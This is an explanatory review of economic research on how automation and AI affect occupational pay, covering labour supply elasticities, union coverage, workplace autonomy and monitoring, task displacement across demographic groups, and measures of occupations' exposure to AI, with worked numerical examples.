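Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2024), in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks when Occupational Labour Supplies are Heterogeneous*, estimated how much supply elasticities differ between occupations. They used German social insurance records for men aged 25 to 59 working full-time in West Germany. They based the estimates on job moves in 1975–1984 so that they would not rely on the changes they wanted to explain, which were those in pay and employment from 1985 to 2010.

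In their model, people choose an occupation by its pay, the cost of switching to it and their personal tastes. The supply elasticity of occupation j is then

θ × Σ τ_i × π_ij × (1 − π_ij) / τ_j

Here τ_i is occupation i's share of employment, π_ij is the share of its workers who are in occupation j five years later (for i = j, the share who stay), and θ measures how strongly pay affects people's choices. The product π(1 − π) is largest when π is one half, which reflects the fact that a small change in pay rarely sways someone who is almost certain to stay in an occupation or almost certain not to enter it.

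For two occupations of equal size, the sum is 0.18 if 10% of each workforce moves to the other over five years, and 0.48 if 40% does. Böhm and colleagues estimate θ at 4.15, which would make the elasticities about 0.7 and 2.0.

The elasticity of labour supply averages 1.8 across the 120 occupations, ranging from 0.3 for doctors and pharmacists to 3.3 for nursery teachers. It is about 1.2 for insurance specialists and 2.5 for salespeople. Supply tends to be less elastic in occupations with licensing rules, many graduates and older workers, which fits Autor and Thompson's argument that expertise limits entry. With a demand elasticity of 1.8, close to what the study assumes, a 20 per cent fall in demand for only one occupation would lower pay by 9.5 per cent for doctors or 3.9 per cent for nursery teachers. But the sample contains only men, so the figure for nursery teachers describes a small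 and unusual part of that workforce.

The elasticities helped to predict how employment grew relative to pay after 1985. In occupations with above-median elasticities, 1 per cent more pay growth went with 3.7 per cent more employment growth, compared with 1.7 per cent in the rest. The difference between the groups is more reliable than the figures, which come from inverting a regression of pay on employment. For all occupations together, that method gives 2.2 per cent, while regressing employment on pay gives about 0.7 per cent.

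### When demand falls in related occupations too

An occupation's supply elasticity measures how the number of workers responds to its pay when pay elsewhere stays the same. If software also lowers pay in the jobs people would otherwise move to, fewer of them leave. Suppose typists have a supply elasticity of 2, and a 1 per cent pay cut for office specialists keeps 1 per cent more people in typing. If pay falls by 10 per cent for typists alone, their number falls by 20 per cent. If pay falls by 10 per cent in both occupations, the number of typists falls by only 10 per cent, as if their supply elasticity were 1.

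Böhm and colleagues estimate the effect of office specialists' pay on typists at about 0.8 per cent, one of the largest among the 14,280 occupation pairs. Motor vehicle drivers' own supply elasticity is about average, but demand fell both for drivers and in the occupations they could most easily enter, so their pay dropped sharply and their employment hardly changed.

Pay tended to change similarly in related occupations throughout the economy. When the regression leaves out pay in other occupations, the estimate of θ drops from 4.15 to 1.81, so workers moved less than half as much as the individual elasticities suggest.

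*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* finds similar clustering in the United States, where automation mainly affects manual occupations that need similar skills. It estimates an average supply elasticity of 3.12, but only 1.10 for moves between occupations that rely on different skills. Because technologies affect similar occupations together, about 40 per cent of the relative changes in demand pass through to wages, and workers recover only about a fifth of their wage losses by changing occupation.

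Labour supply is much less elastic in the short run. The same study estimates a short-run elasticity of 0.07 between 15 broad groups of occupations. With a demand elasticity of 1, a 20 per cent fall in demand would lower pay by almost 19 per cent at first, but by only about 5 per cent once supply had become as elastic as the long-run average. A comparison over 30 years could therefore miss a large but temporary fall in pay.

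Easy exit is thus a good explanation for a weak pay response in a single declining occupation. It is less convincing for routine work as a whole, because the nearest alternatives for clerks and machine operators are often other routine jobs.

### Union contracts and routine pay

The analysis so far has assumed that wages can fall. If a union contract keeps bookkeepers' pay fixed, a 20 per cent fall in demand for their labour lowers employment by 20 per cent. If the contract allows a 5 per cent pay cut and the elasticity of labour demand is 1, employment falls by about 15 per cent. Where unions are strong, automation should therefore affect pay less and employment more.

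*Automation and occupational wage trends*, Parolin's 2019 working paper on 15 OECD countries and the 50 US states, finds that collective bargaining coverage matters more for wage growth in highly routine occupations than in others. These occupations also lose coverage faster when national coverage declines. Countries where coverage fell therefore tended to have slower relative wage growth in routine work.

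The paper estimates that if US union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, earnings in highly routine occupations might have grown as fast as those in low-paid occupations up to 2015, instead of falling behind them. This doesn't imply that clerks would have kept up with managers.

Parolin (2021), in *Automation, occupational earnings trends, and the moderating role of organized labor*, used data on 3.3 million employed American adults from 1983 to 2017. Where unions covered more of an industry's workers in a state, earnings in routine occupations held up better, but those occupations' share of employment fell faster. If union coverage had stayed at its 1983 level, the relative earnings of routine occupations might not have declined at all, and earnings might not have polarised in the 1990s. But the average routine intensity of American jobs might have fallen by 21 per cent more than it did.

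These results make pay trends weaker evidence about automation, whether pay falls or holds steady. A union can hide a fall in demand for workers by protecting their pay, and the loss of a union can lower pay in routine jobs even if demand stays the same.

### Is union decline separate from automation?

Parolin estimates the effects of stable union coverage as if unions could have stopped declining while technology developed as before. But automation may itself have weakened unions. *Robots Steal Jobs From Unions*, Bocconi University's summary of research by Agnolin, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, links union decline to robots.

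Automation could reduce union coverage most simply by removing jobs from heavily unionised occupations. Suppose unions cover 30 per cent of routine workers and 15 per cent of everyone else. If routine jobs shrink from 40 to 30 per cent of employment, total coverage falls only from 21 to 19.5 per cent. A much larger decline would need another cause, such as lower coverage within the same occupations. If the growing occupations were teaching and nursing, which have strong unions, the shift in jobs could raise total coverage.

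Automation can also weaken unions in the jobs that remain, because an employer who could buy a machine has less reason to give in to a wage demand. In that case, part of the pay loss that Parolin attributes to falling union coverage is an indirect effect of automation, and controlling for coverage would remove it from the estimated effect of automation. Higher union wages can in turn encourage automation by making machines a better investment, just as higher wages in Japan led Nissan to use more robots there than in India.

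Similar machines were on sale across the American states and the 15 OECD countries, yet bargaining coverage differed considerably. This suggests that labour law and politics affected pay in routine jobs independently of technology. The comparison doesn't show how much of the decline in coverage law and politics caused, since the states and countries also had different industries.

Bargaining also seems to affect how technology changes graduates' pay. In a cross-country comparison led by Diessner (2024), technological change raised the wages and benefits of university-educated workers relative to others, and the increase was larger where collective bargaining was weak.

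### Autonomy and wage growth in Western Europe

Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Occupational autonomy and wage divergence*, argue that power at work explains recent European wage trends better than routine tasks do. They find that wages grew faster in occupations with more autonomy, which they define as workers' control and influence over how they work. They also find that neither routine intensity nor offshoring explains why occupational wages diverged.

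Their slides on an earlier version of the study, *Wage inequality* (2023), give the details. The data come from an EU household survey and cover about 808,000 observations of full-time private-sector employees in 15 countries between 2003 and 2018. The autonomy index combines five O*NET ratings: making decisions and solving problems, thinking creatively, developing objectives and strategies, responsibility for results, and how often people make decisions. The wage equation has this form:

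log wage = β₁ × autonomy × year + β₂ × routine intensity × year + β₃ × offshoring × year + controls + error

The controls include education, age, sex and migrant status. They also include a constant for each occupation in each industry and country, and one for each industry in each country and year. The coefficients therefore measure how wage growth differed between occupations in the same industry and country.

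| Score for the occupation | Extra wage growth per year for one point on the index (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Routine intensity | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Offshoring | 0.03 | 0.04 |

An extra 0.27 points a year adds up to about 3.3 per cent over 12 years. The estimate for routine intensity is precise enough to be informative. At the lower end of its margin of error, one more point on the routine index would mean only about 1.2 per cent less pay after 15 years.

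Rabensteiner and Guschanski also plot each occupation's annual wage growth against its routine score alone. The slope of this basic regression is practically zero.

Autonomy helps explain why wages grew slowly for cleaners, guards, care workers and sales staff, a group that the routine hypothesis largely leaves out. Their work is mostly non-routine, so computers should not have replaced them. Real pay rose by 34 per cent for managers but by 4.8 per cent for service and sales workers, and the managers' pay advantage widened from 96 to 151 per cent. Autonomy accounts for about 25 of those 55 percentage points, so more than half of the increase has other causes.

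*The role of between- and within-occupation differences in wage inequality trends* (2024), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, examined six countries between 2002 and 2018. The share of wage inequality explained by differences between occupations rose in Finland and the United Kingdom but fell in Spain, France, Poland and Romania. This share can fall even when pay gaps between occupations widen, if inequality within occupations grows faster.

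### How monitoring could lower pay

The slides draw on a theory by Skott and Guy (2007), who argue that information technology lowers the pay of workers whose effort it makes easier to monitor. In a simple version, a worker puts in the required effort only if the risk of losing the job outweighs the cost of the effort. The lowest wage that achieves this is

wage = pay in the next best job + cost of effort ÷ chance of being caught slacking

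Suppose a warehouse worker could earn 14 dollars an hour elsewhere, and effort costs the worker the equivalent of 1 dollar an hour. If the employer catches one slacker in four, the job has to pay 18 dollars an hour to deter slacking. If a handheld scanner raises that to one in two, 16 dollars is enough. Pay falls by 11 per cent, even though the employer needs just as much work as before and the scanner has replaced part of the supervisor's job rather than the worker's.

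Rabensteiner and Guschanski find that the wage premium for autonomy rose faster in countries and industries with more employee monitoring and outsourcing, and in countries where minimum wages declined. American evidence supports a role for outsourcing. In *Outsourcing, Occupationally Homogeneous Employers, and Wage Inequality in the United States*, Handwerker (2022) finds that pay in low-wage occupations is strongly related to how concentrated an employer's workforce is in a few occupations, as a cleaning contractor's is. Changes in this concentration contributed substantially to wage inequality in the first half of the 2004–2019 period.

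*Autonomy and wage divergence* (2022), an earlier version of the European study, found that the autonomy premium rose faster where technology advanced faster. Monitoring could explain this, but so could computers that make decision-makers more productive. The slides show that firms use data analytics both to monitor employees and to improve production, so investment in computers isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

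### Is autonomy another measure of non-routine work?

The autonomy index overlaps heavily with measures of abstract tasks, because two of its five ratings are for solving problems and thinking creatively. An alternative version in the slides uses three O*NET ratings that the economist David Deming used to measure decision-making.

Indices of routine work also measure autonomy. The PIAAC index that Agasisti and colleagues used consists mostly of questions about whether workers can choose the order, method and speed of their work. Rabensteiner and Guschanski's longest autonomy index includes a reverse-scored item on whether equipment sets the pace of work, which is also part of O*NET's score for routine manual tasks.

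Controlling for routine intensity doesn't solve this problem, because routine work is most common in the middle of the pay ranking, while autonomy and abstract work are both most common at the top. Suppose pay grows 0.3 points a year faster for each extra point of abstract work, autonomy has no effect, and each extra point of autonomy goes with 0.9 points more abstract work. A regression that leaves out abstract work would then give autonomy a coefficient of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, the same as the actual estimate.

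To separate the effect of autonomy from that of analytical work, a regression needs to include both. *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2021) uses the standard set of measures, which separates non-routine analytical and personal tasks from routine cognitive and routine manual ones. The robustness checks in the 2023 slides use other measures of routine and manual work, information content and face-to-face contact, but no separate score for non-routine analytical tasks. The estimates in the slides show that routine intensity predicts European wage growth poorly, but they do not show that autonomy matters apart from analytical work.

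A better test of whether control matters in itself could be to compare wage growth in two countries where machine operators do the same tasks but have different amounts of control over them. The index assumes that autonomy is a fixed feature of an occupation, but *Same class, different work conditions* (Paskov, 2025) finds that it differs widely across 26 European countries among similar employees of the same class, especially working-class employees. *The convergence and divergence of job discretion between occupations and institutional regimes* (Holman and Rafferty) also finds that workers' discretion changed at different rates between 1995 and 2010.

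*The rise in the supervisory wage gap in Western Europe* (2026), also by Rabensteiner and Guschanski, separates the explanations more directly. It compares employees who supervise others with those who don't, adjusting for occupation, education and other traits. Supervisors' pay advantage in 15 countries was about 15 per cent in 2003 and rose by 6.8 percentage points by 2022. The study tests three possible causes:

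- **Ability.** British surveys follow the same people over time. Allowing for each person's lasting ability in each role reduces the British increase, 6.3 points, by only about a fifth.
- **Job content.** In a survey of 569 British firms, the gap also widened in firms that didn't grow or give supervisors more people to manage. Across Europe, its growth had no systematic relation to task complexity or investment in computers.
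- **Bargaining power.** The gap grew more where employers made greater use of digital monitoring, outsourcing and offshoring, and where wage coordination weakened.

This is better evidence for workplace power than the autonomy index, because changes in tasks were tested as an explanation and largely did not account for the result. However, the evidence on bargaining power still consists of correlations across industries and countries. Supervisors are also a much broader group than managers, making up about 28 per cent of employees in the European data.

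Oesch found that employment in Western Europe grew strongly among managers and professionals. If managers' pay had risen only because they gained bargaining power, employers should have wanted fewer of them. Rising demand for their work therefore probably explains part of the rise in managers' pay, even if monitoring and weaker wage-setting institutions also held down pay for the people they manage.

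## Occupations compared with workers, demographic groups and industries

When a bookkeeper loses a job to software and becomes a shop assistant, even a perfect measure of what bookkeeping pays would miss the worker's pay cut. It would also miss any fall in shop assistants' pay as more people compete for their jobs. Some economists therefore compare demographic groups, places or individual workers instead of occupations, and several find substantial effects of automation on pay.

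### Losses that leave an occupation or spread

Suppose 100 bookkeepers earn 20 dollars an hour and 100 shop assistants earn 16. Software takes over part of the bookkeeping, 40 bookkeepers become shop assistants, and pay falls by 10 per cent in both occupations.

| Workers | Number | Pay before ($) | Pay after ($) | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers who stay | 60 | 20.00 | 18.00 | −10 |
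| Bookkeepers who become shop assistants | 40 | 20.00 | 14.40 | −28 |
| Original shop assistants | 100 | 16.00 | 14.40 | −10 |

Pay fell equally in both occupations, so comparing them shows no routine penalty. But the people who started as bookkeepers lost an average of 17 per cent of their pay, and the average wage of all 200 workers fell 14 per cent, from 18 dollars to 15.48.

Like the basic regression, the comparison does not capture changes in the general level of wages. If the software made goods cheap enough to raise every real wage 15 per cent above its level in the table, the bookkeepers who stayed and the original shop assistants would earn 3.5 per cent more than at the start, while the bookkeepers who moved would still earn 17 per cent less. The difference in wage growth between the occupations would again be zero.

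### Task displacement in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, compare wage growth across 500 demographic groups rather than occupations. If a woman without a degree takes a pay cut when she moves from bookkeeping to shop work, she stays in the same group, so her pay cut lowers that group's wage growth.

They estimate the share of its tasks that each group lost directly to automation, which they call task displacement. No survey records this, so they infer it from each industry's labour share, the part of its value added that goes to workers. In their model, automation always reduces the labour share, whereas a technology that makes people better at their existing tasks may raise or lower it. They also assume that only routine tasks can be automated and that all groups in an industry lose their routine tasks at the same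 rate.

In the supplement to the article, Acemoglu and Restrepo define the measure as a sum over industries:

task displacement of group g = Σ_i ω_gi × (R_gi / R_i) × D_i

Here ω_gi is the share of the group's wages earned in industry i. R_gi is the share of those wages that comes from routine jobs, and R_i is the same share for everyone in the industry. D_i is the percentage fall in the industry's labour share due to automation.

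Suppose a group earns 40 per cent of its wages in car manufacturing, where automation has reduced the labour share by 20 per cent. Routine jobs provide 60 per cent of the group's wages there, but only 40 per cent of all wages in the industry. Car manufacturing adds 0.4 × 1.5 × 20 = 12 points to the group's displacement. The group earns the rest of its wages in health care, where the labour share fell by 2 per cent and routine jobs provide half as large a share of the group's wages as of all wages in the industry. Health care adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.6 points. In total, the group has lost about 12.6 per cent of its tasks.

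Acemoglu and Restrepo measure D_i in two ways, using data on 49 industries from 1987 to 2016. The simpler measure attributes the whole fall in an industry's labour share to automation. Their preferred measure includes only the part of the fall they can predict from the industry's adoption of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, which together account for 45 per cent of the changes in labour shares.

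They then estimate an equation of this form for 1980 to 2016:

change in log real wage of group g = a + β × task displacement + γ × exposure to growing industries + education and gender terms + error

The education and gender terms allow for the possibility that technology favours graduates or women for reasons unrelated to displacement, as in the older theory of skill-biased change. The estimate of β is clearly negative. Task displacement accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the differences in wage growth between groups, while the standard forms of skill-biased change account for about 10 per cent. Employment also fell in the groups that lost more tasks.

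Like the basic regression, this one misses gains that everyone shares, and also ripple effects on other groups. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore add a model of the whole economy, in which more similar groups compete more closely. In the model, automation accounts for about half of the changes in the wage structure and 80 per cent of the rise in graduates' pay advantage. It reduced real wages by 8.8 per cent for men who didn't finish high school and by 2.3 per cent for comparable women, although it raised productivity by 3.4 per cent over the whole period. These figures depend on outside estimates of how much money automation saves, so they are less certain than the differences between groups.

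### How a large group effect can leave occupational pay unchanged

In the bookkeeping example, suppose that none of the 200 workers has a degree, and that there are also 100 managers, all graduates, whose pay doesn't change. A comparison by education shows a 14 per cent loss for people without degrees. A comparison by occupation shows a routine penalty of only 5 percentage points, because bookkeepers' pay fell by 10 per cent and pay in the other two occupations fell by 5 per cent on average. Both calculations are correct, but the one by occupation includes the shop assistants' losses in the benchmark.

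Task displacement also contains more information than an occupation's routine score. It distinguishes a machine operator in an industry that bought many robots from one in an industry that bought few, whereas the basic regression gives both the same score and averages their pay.

The same reasoning weakens an objection from the think tank EPI. According to EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt found no relation between changes in occupations' employment shares and changes in their relative pay in the 1980s, 1990s or 2000s. EPI concludes from this that employment shifts between occupations can't explain rising inequality. But in the example, employment shifts towards the lower-paid occupation while relative pay stays the same, and the former bookkeepers still lose a lot.

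### Objections to the 50 to 70 per cent estimate

The weakest step is inferring automation from labour shares. If a union collapses and wages in an industry drop, with no new machines, the labour share may fall, and people in routine jobs may well lose the most. The simpler measure would count this as task displacement, and the regression would then show that displaced groups had lost pay.

The preferred measure is better protected because it is based on machines and software that firms bought. Even so, the industries that bought the most robots may also have faced more imports or lost more union members. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for Chinese import competition, union decline, industry concentration and firms' mark-ups, and the estimated effect of displacement hardly changes, which is good evidence against those explanations. However, all the information about automation comes from 49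 industries, so the 500 groups are not 500 independent tests. An unmeasured change in a few large industries could affect many groups at once.

The assumption that everyone in an industry loses routine tasks at the same rate is also doubtful. If a car maker installs welding robots, its welders lose tasks but its payroll clerks don't. The formula spreads the loss across both, so groups with many clerks would appear more displaced than they were.

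Comparing demographic groups also raises a selection problem. About 26 per cent of working-age Americans had been to college in 1970, and almost 60 per cent had by 2017. People without any college education therefore make up a smaller share of the working-age population, and they may be less able on average than before, for reasons the census doesn't record. The regression's education terms control for any such change if it affects everyone with the same schooling equally, but not if it differs by age, sex or race.

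Other critics prefer political explanations. ITIF (2021), a think tank that favours faster technological change, points out that the wages of more and less educated Americans began to diverge in 1981. It links this to the Reagan government, weaker unions and more low-skilled immigration. The timing alone doesn't separate these causes from automation, since industrial robots and office software were also spreading in the 1980s. The controls for union decline count against the part of this explanation that relies on weaker unions.

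EPI's data show that capital stock growth slowed from 5.1 per cent a year in 1995–2002 to 1.7 per cent in 2007–2016, and software growth slowed from 16.3 to 4.2 per cent. Yet the pay gap between the 95th percentile and the median widened faster after 2000 than before, by 1 log point a year compared with 0.76. Mishel (2022), in *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression*, argues that there has been no basis since the mid-1990s for treating automation as a significant cause of inequality. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate covers 1980 to 2016 as a single period, so it could be right even if most of the effect came early. In that case, it would explain little about why top pay kept rising faster than the median.

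The 50 to 70 per cent figure also covers only differences between groups. EPI calculates that about 60 per cent of the rise in wage inequality was among people with the same level of education. If the other 40 per cent were the entire rise in inequality between groups, and automation explained half of it, automation would account for about a fifth of the total rise. The true share could be higher, because the 500 groups also differ by age, sex, race and birthplace, but it is well below 50 to 70 per cent of the total.

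### Worse jobs or lower pay in the same jobs

Displaced workers may lose pay because they move to worse jobs, or because pay falls in the jobs they and others already hold. *Routine-biased technological change and wages by education level* (Bosquet, Maarek and Moiteaux, 2021), a study from CY Cergy Paris University, separated these two effects. It compared wage growth in 722 American local labour markets from 1970 to 2010, after adjusting wages for age, sex and race.

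Areas with a lot of routine work might differ in other ways that affect pay, so Bosquet and colleagues predicted each area's routine share from its mix of industries in 1960 and the national share of routine jobs in each industry ten years before the decade being studied. Where routine jobs made up 5.7 percentage points more of employment, wages over the next ten years grew 3.3 per cent less for people who had never been to college and 2.5 per cent less for people with some college but no four-year degree. There was little or no effect on people with four-year degrees. The result depends heavily on how well this method works, because estimates made without it are only about a third as large for people who had never been to college and a quarter as large for those with some college.

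They then split the change in each area's average wage into changes in pay within occupations and the effect of workers moving between occupations. The weights were each occupation's employment share and pay, averaged over the start and end of the decade. In the example with 200 workers, the average wage falls by 2.52 dollars. Lower pay within the two occupations accounts for 1.76 dollars, or 70 per cent, and moves to shop work account for the other 0.76 dollars.

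In the actual data, moves to worse occupations and industries account for only 10 to 20 per cent of the wage effect. Routine jobs had paid people without four-year degrees little more than manual jobs did, so moving from routine to manual work lowered their pay only slightly. Most of the loss came from lower pay within both routine and manual occupations, including the low-paid service jobs where Autor and Dorn expected technology to raise pay. If displaced workers hold down pay in cleaning and care as well as in routine jobs, comparing these occupations will show only a small wage penalty for routine work, even if the total loss is large.

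The share due to moves is probably too low, though, because the main calculation uses four broad categories: routine, manual, abstract and unclassified. When a machinist becomes a telephone clerk, both jobs count as routine, so any pay cut is counted as a change within that category. Bosquet and colleagues also ran a version with 77 occupations as a check, but even that version can't detect moves between employers that pay differently for the same work.

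*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies this kind of loss. A rent here is the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere, for instance because of a union contract or a licence. It doesn't include extra pay for skill or danger. A factory worker might earn 27 dollars an hour in a unionised plant but only 20 elsewhere. The employer has more to gain from automating that worker's job than the job of an equally productive worker who earns 20.

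By one set of estimates, automation moved Americans out of jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than they could earn elsewhere. In groups exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where such jobs are common. Automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in inequality between groups, with 42 percentage points coming from lower demand for labour and 10 from the loss of this extra pay, or "rents". Automation therefore widened the gaps between groups but narrowed them within the groups it affected, so it can't explain the growth in inequality among similar people.

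Rents are hard to distinguish from skill that the data don't record, because a high wage in one industry could mean that its workers are better. Acemoglu and Restrepo also look at how much pay people lose when they are laid off and how rarely people quit. They find a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that skill explains everything. Their estimates imply that the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation. An extra worker added more to output in those jobs than in lower-paid work, so a planner would have put more people in them instead of replacing them. If this is right, automation produced little productivity growth that could raise everyone's wages.

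Swedish records give a smaller estimate of individual losses. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) compared people whose occupations later shrank with similar people in other occupations. The decline reduced total earnings between 1986 and 2013 by no more than 2 to 5 per cent on average, and by up to 8 to 11 per cent for those who had been among the lowest paid in their occupation. The losses came from lower pay, fewer years in work, and more time in unemployment and retraining, and hourly wages capture only the first of these.

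The Swedish study follows people after they leave an occupation, so it counts the 28 per cent loss in the bookkeeping example. But it would miss much of the loss that spreads to other occupations. The former bookkeepers lost 17 per cent and the original shop assistants 10 per cent, so comparing the two would show a loss of only 7 percentage points. The modest Swedish figures are therefore good evidence that most people coped with the decline of their occupation, but weaker evidence that automation had little effect on wages overall.

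### Robots and relative pay in European industries

Comparing industries can make automation appear to benefit the workers it threatens most. In *The effects of automation on workers' wages*, Madoń (2024) used earnings data on about 28 million workers in 20 European countries between 2010 and 2018. Madoń divided the workers into 16 sectors and four task groups, and calculated the median wage in each combination relative to the country's median. Madoń then related changes in this ratio to changes in the number of robots per thousand workers. To exclude robots that firms bought because of local labour shortages, Madoń predicted the number of robots in each sector from the number in the same sector in other countries.

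Where more robots were installed, relative pay rose for routine and non-routine manual workers and didn't change for professionals and others in non-routine cognitive work. The gain for non-routine manual workers was more than twice as large in Eastern Europe as in the West. Madoń links the difference to foreign investment, because robots in the East often came with new car factories and expanding industries, while firms in Western Europe also used them to save on high labour costs. The share of routine manual workers fell where robots spread in the West, but not in the East.

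These results conflict less with the American losses than they seem to. A Western European machine operator who leaves a car plant for a warehouse drops out of the car industry's average. The study adjusts for the share of women, graduates and part-time workers in each group, but not for unrecorded skill, so pay could rise partly because the better operators stayed. Madoń also notes evidence from Spain that robots drove out less productive firms, which would raise the sector's average pay without anyone getting a raise. The study also measures pay relative to the national median, so it can't show whether robots raised wages nationally.

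German evidence fits this reading. According to Madoń's summary, Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots had almost no effect on average wages, because gains for workers who kept their jobs in the same plant offset substantial losses for those who had to change employer.

### When workers in one occupation have different skills

An occupation's average wage can also be misleading when most of its workers stay. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, study a model in which workers have a separate level of skill in each task. As in Autor and Thompson's model, workers have to do every task in their occupation that machines don't, so when a machine takes over one task, they spend more time on the others. The workers who were best at the automated task lose the most, even if the occupation doesn't shrink.

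A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect on average pay. Clerks spend half their time recording transactions and half advising clients, and their pay is the average of what they produce per hour at each task. Then software takes over the recording.

| Worker | Output per hour, recording ($) | Output per hour, advising ($) | Pay before ($) | Pay after ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
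| Clerk who is good at recording | 30 | 10 | 20 | 14 (in another job) |
| Clerk who is good with clients | 16 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| Salesperson | 8 | 28 | 20 (in sales) | 28 (as a clerk) |

The first clerk would earn only 10 dollars by staying, and leaves for a job that pays 14. The salesperson would previously have earned 18 dollars as a clerk, less than in sales, but can now earn 28 and becomes one. Clerks' average pay rises from 20 to 26 dollars, or 30 per cent. But the average pay of the two original clerks falls from 20 to 19 dollars, and the first clerk's pay falls by 30 per cent. Correcting for a change in general ability wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the job now rewards a different ability.

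To estimate how large such effects could be, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each category. In only 2 per cent of occupations does a single category take up more than half the time. They inferred people's skills from an American survey that has followed the same people since 1979. If someone works first as a software engineer and then as an economist, the first wage helps them infer the person's coding skill, and comparing it with the second helps them infer the person's writing skill. They can also learn from the jobs people don't choose, since a good coder who stays an economist probably couldn't earn more as an engineer.

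They then simulated automation of the tasks most exposed to large language models, mainly processing information in office and administrative jobs. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, largely because the people holding those jobs changed. But among workers who started in those occupations, greater exposure was associated with worse wage outcomes. Workers who specialised in processing information tended to leave and lose pay, while those who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stayed and gained. People who moved in from other occupations gained the most.

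The same simulation for industrial robots produced smaller changes in who holds which job. People's abilities differ more in processing information than in the tasks that robots take over, so occupational averages may be an even poorer guide to individual losses from language models than to those from factory automation.

Freund and Mann keep the price of each occupation's output fixed to isolate the effect of changing tasks. Their model therefore leaves out the falling prices and competition for jobs that spread losses in the bookkeeping example. If software made clerical services much cheaper, even clerks who are good with clients could earn less.

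## Pay growth in occupations exposed to AI

Because modern AI systems learn from examples, an index of routine work is a poor guide to which jobs they might affect. Economists therefore replace routine intensity in the basic regression with exposure, the extent to which AI could perform an occupation's tasks. Studies of Europe in the 2010s found that pay in exposed occupations grew as fast as pay in other occupations, or slightly faster. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of young Americans in exposed occupations has fallen well behind, but base pay has not.

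### How researchers score exposure

*New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024) compares two scores of occupations' exposure to AI, which are based on very different evidence. Felten and colleagues started from tests of AI performance in areas such as image recognition and translation. They asked online workers which of 52 human abilities listed in O*NET each area relates to. An occupation gets a high score if it relies on abilities in which AI improved a lot between 2010 and 2015. Webb compared patents with job descriptions. An occupation gets a high score if its tasks contain pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "classify" and "data", that often appear in AI patents.

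The two scores rank occupations differently. Mathematicians, finance professionals and software developers are near the top of Felten's ranking, and cleaners are at the bottom. Livestock farmers top Webb's ranking, while university teachers come last and general secretaries are in the bottom five, although drafting letters is an obvious use for a language model. The rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.20. The text of the paper gives 0.64, but its table shows that this is the correlation between Webb's scores for AI and for ordinary software. A study that uses Webb's AI score may therefore partly measure the effects of ordinary software.

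Engberg, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Tasks, Skills and Wages*, extended the ability-based method so that the scores can change every year. Before an adjustment for social skills, the yearly change in occupation j's exposure is

change in exposure = Σ_a importance_ja × (Σ_k relevance_ak × progress_k)

Here importance_ja is how much the occupation needs ability a, relevance_ak is how closely AI application k relates to that ability, and progress_k is how much the application improved during the year. Suppose image recognition improves by 2 points and language modelling by 1, and each has a relevance of 0.9, image recognition for near vision and language modelling for understanding speech. An occupation with an importance of 0.5 for near vision and 0.8 for understanding speech gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.62 points. The index deducts points from occupations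 that need strong social skills, on the assumption that AI is less likely to replace them.

Recent American studies often measure exposure to AI with a language model's ratings. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) mainly uses scores based on GPT-4's ratings of every task in O*NET. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require extra software.

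None of these scores measures actual use of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also use the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with the language model Claude to tasks in O*NET. The index separates conversations in which Claude does a task for someone from those in which it helps the person do it. It covers only one company's product, so it may miss occupations whose workers prefer other products.

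### Exposed occupations are often well paid

Routine work is most common in the middle of the pay ranking, while exposure to AI rises with pay. Albanesi and colleagues ranked European workers by pay in 2011, in centiles. Workers in the most exposed third of occupations on Felten's score were at about the 78th centile on average, and those in the least exposed third were at about the 39th. On Webb's score, the averages were the 70th and 40th centiles.

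Özgul, Fregin and colleagues (2024), in *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation*, found the same pattern in Germany. On Webb's scores, exposure to robots falls as pay rises, exposure to software peaks in middle-paid occupations, and exposure to AI is highest in the highest-paid. Occupations that consist mainly of analytical, non-routine tasks are more exposed to AI than routine ones.

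A regression of pay growth on AI exposure largely compares well-paid occupations, which tend to be more exposed, with badly paid ones. If managers' pay rises because they gain bargaining power, the increase will wrongly appear to be an effect of AI. If a higher minimum wage raises pay at the bottom, AI will appear to have lowered pay in exposed occupations.

An occupation's AI exposure score doesn't predict whether its pay should rise or fall. Under the routine hypothesis, computers replace routine labour, but Engberg and colleagues point out that a high exposure score only means AI probably applies to the occupation. AI may replace some workers there and make others more productive.

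### Europe before generative AI

In the 2010s, AI mostly meant systems for tasks such as recognising images, translating text and detecting fraud. Few firms used them. Engberg and colleagues cite a report that 6 to 10 per cent of German firms had adopted AI by about 2020. Studies of this period therefore cover an earlier technology and measure potential use far more than actual use.

Albanesi and colleagues compared occupations within six broad sectors in 16 European countries between 2011 and 2019. An occupation's share of employment grew by an extra 2.6 per cent if it ranked 25 places higher out of 100 on Webb's measure of AI exposure, and by an extra 4.3 per cent if it did so on Felten's. The gains were concentrated in occupations with highly educated workers.

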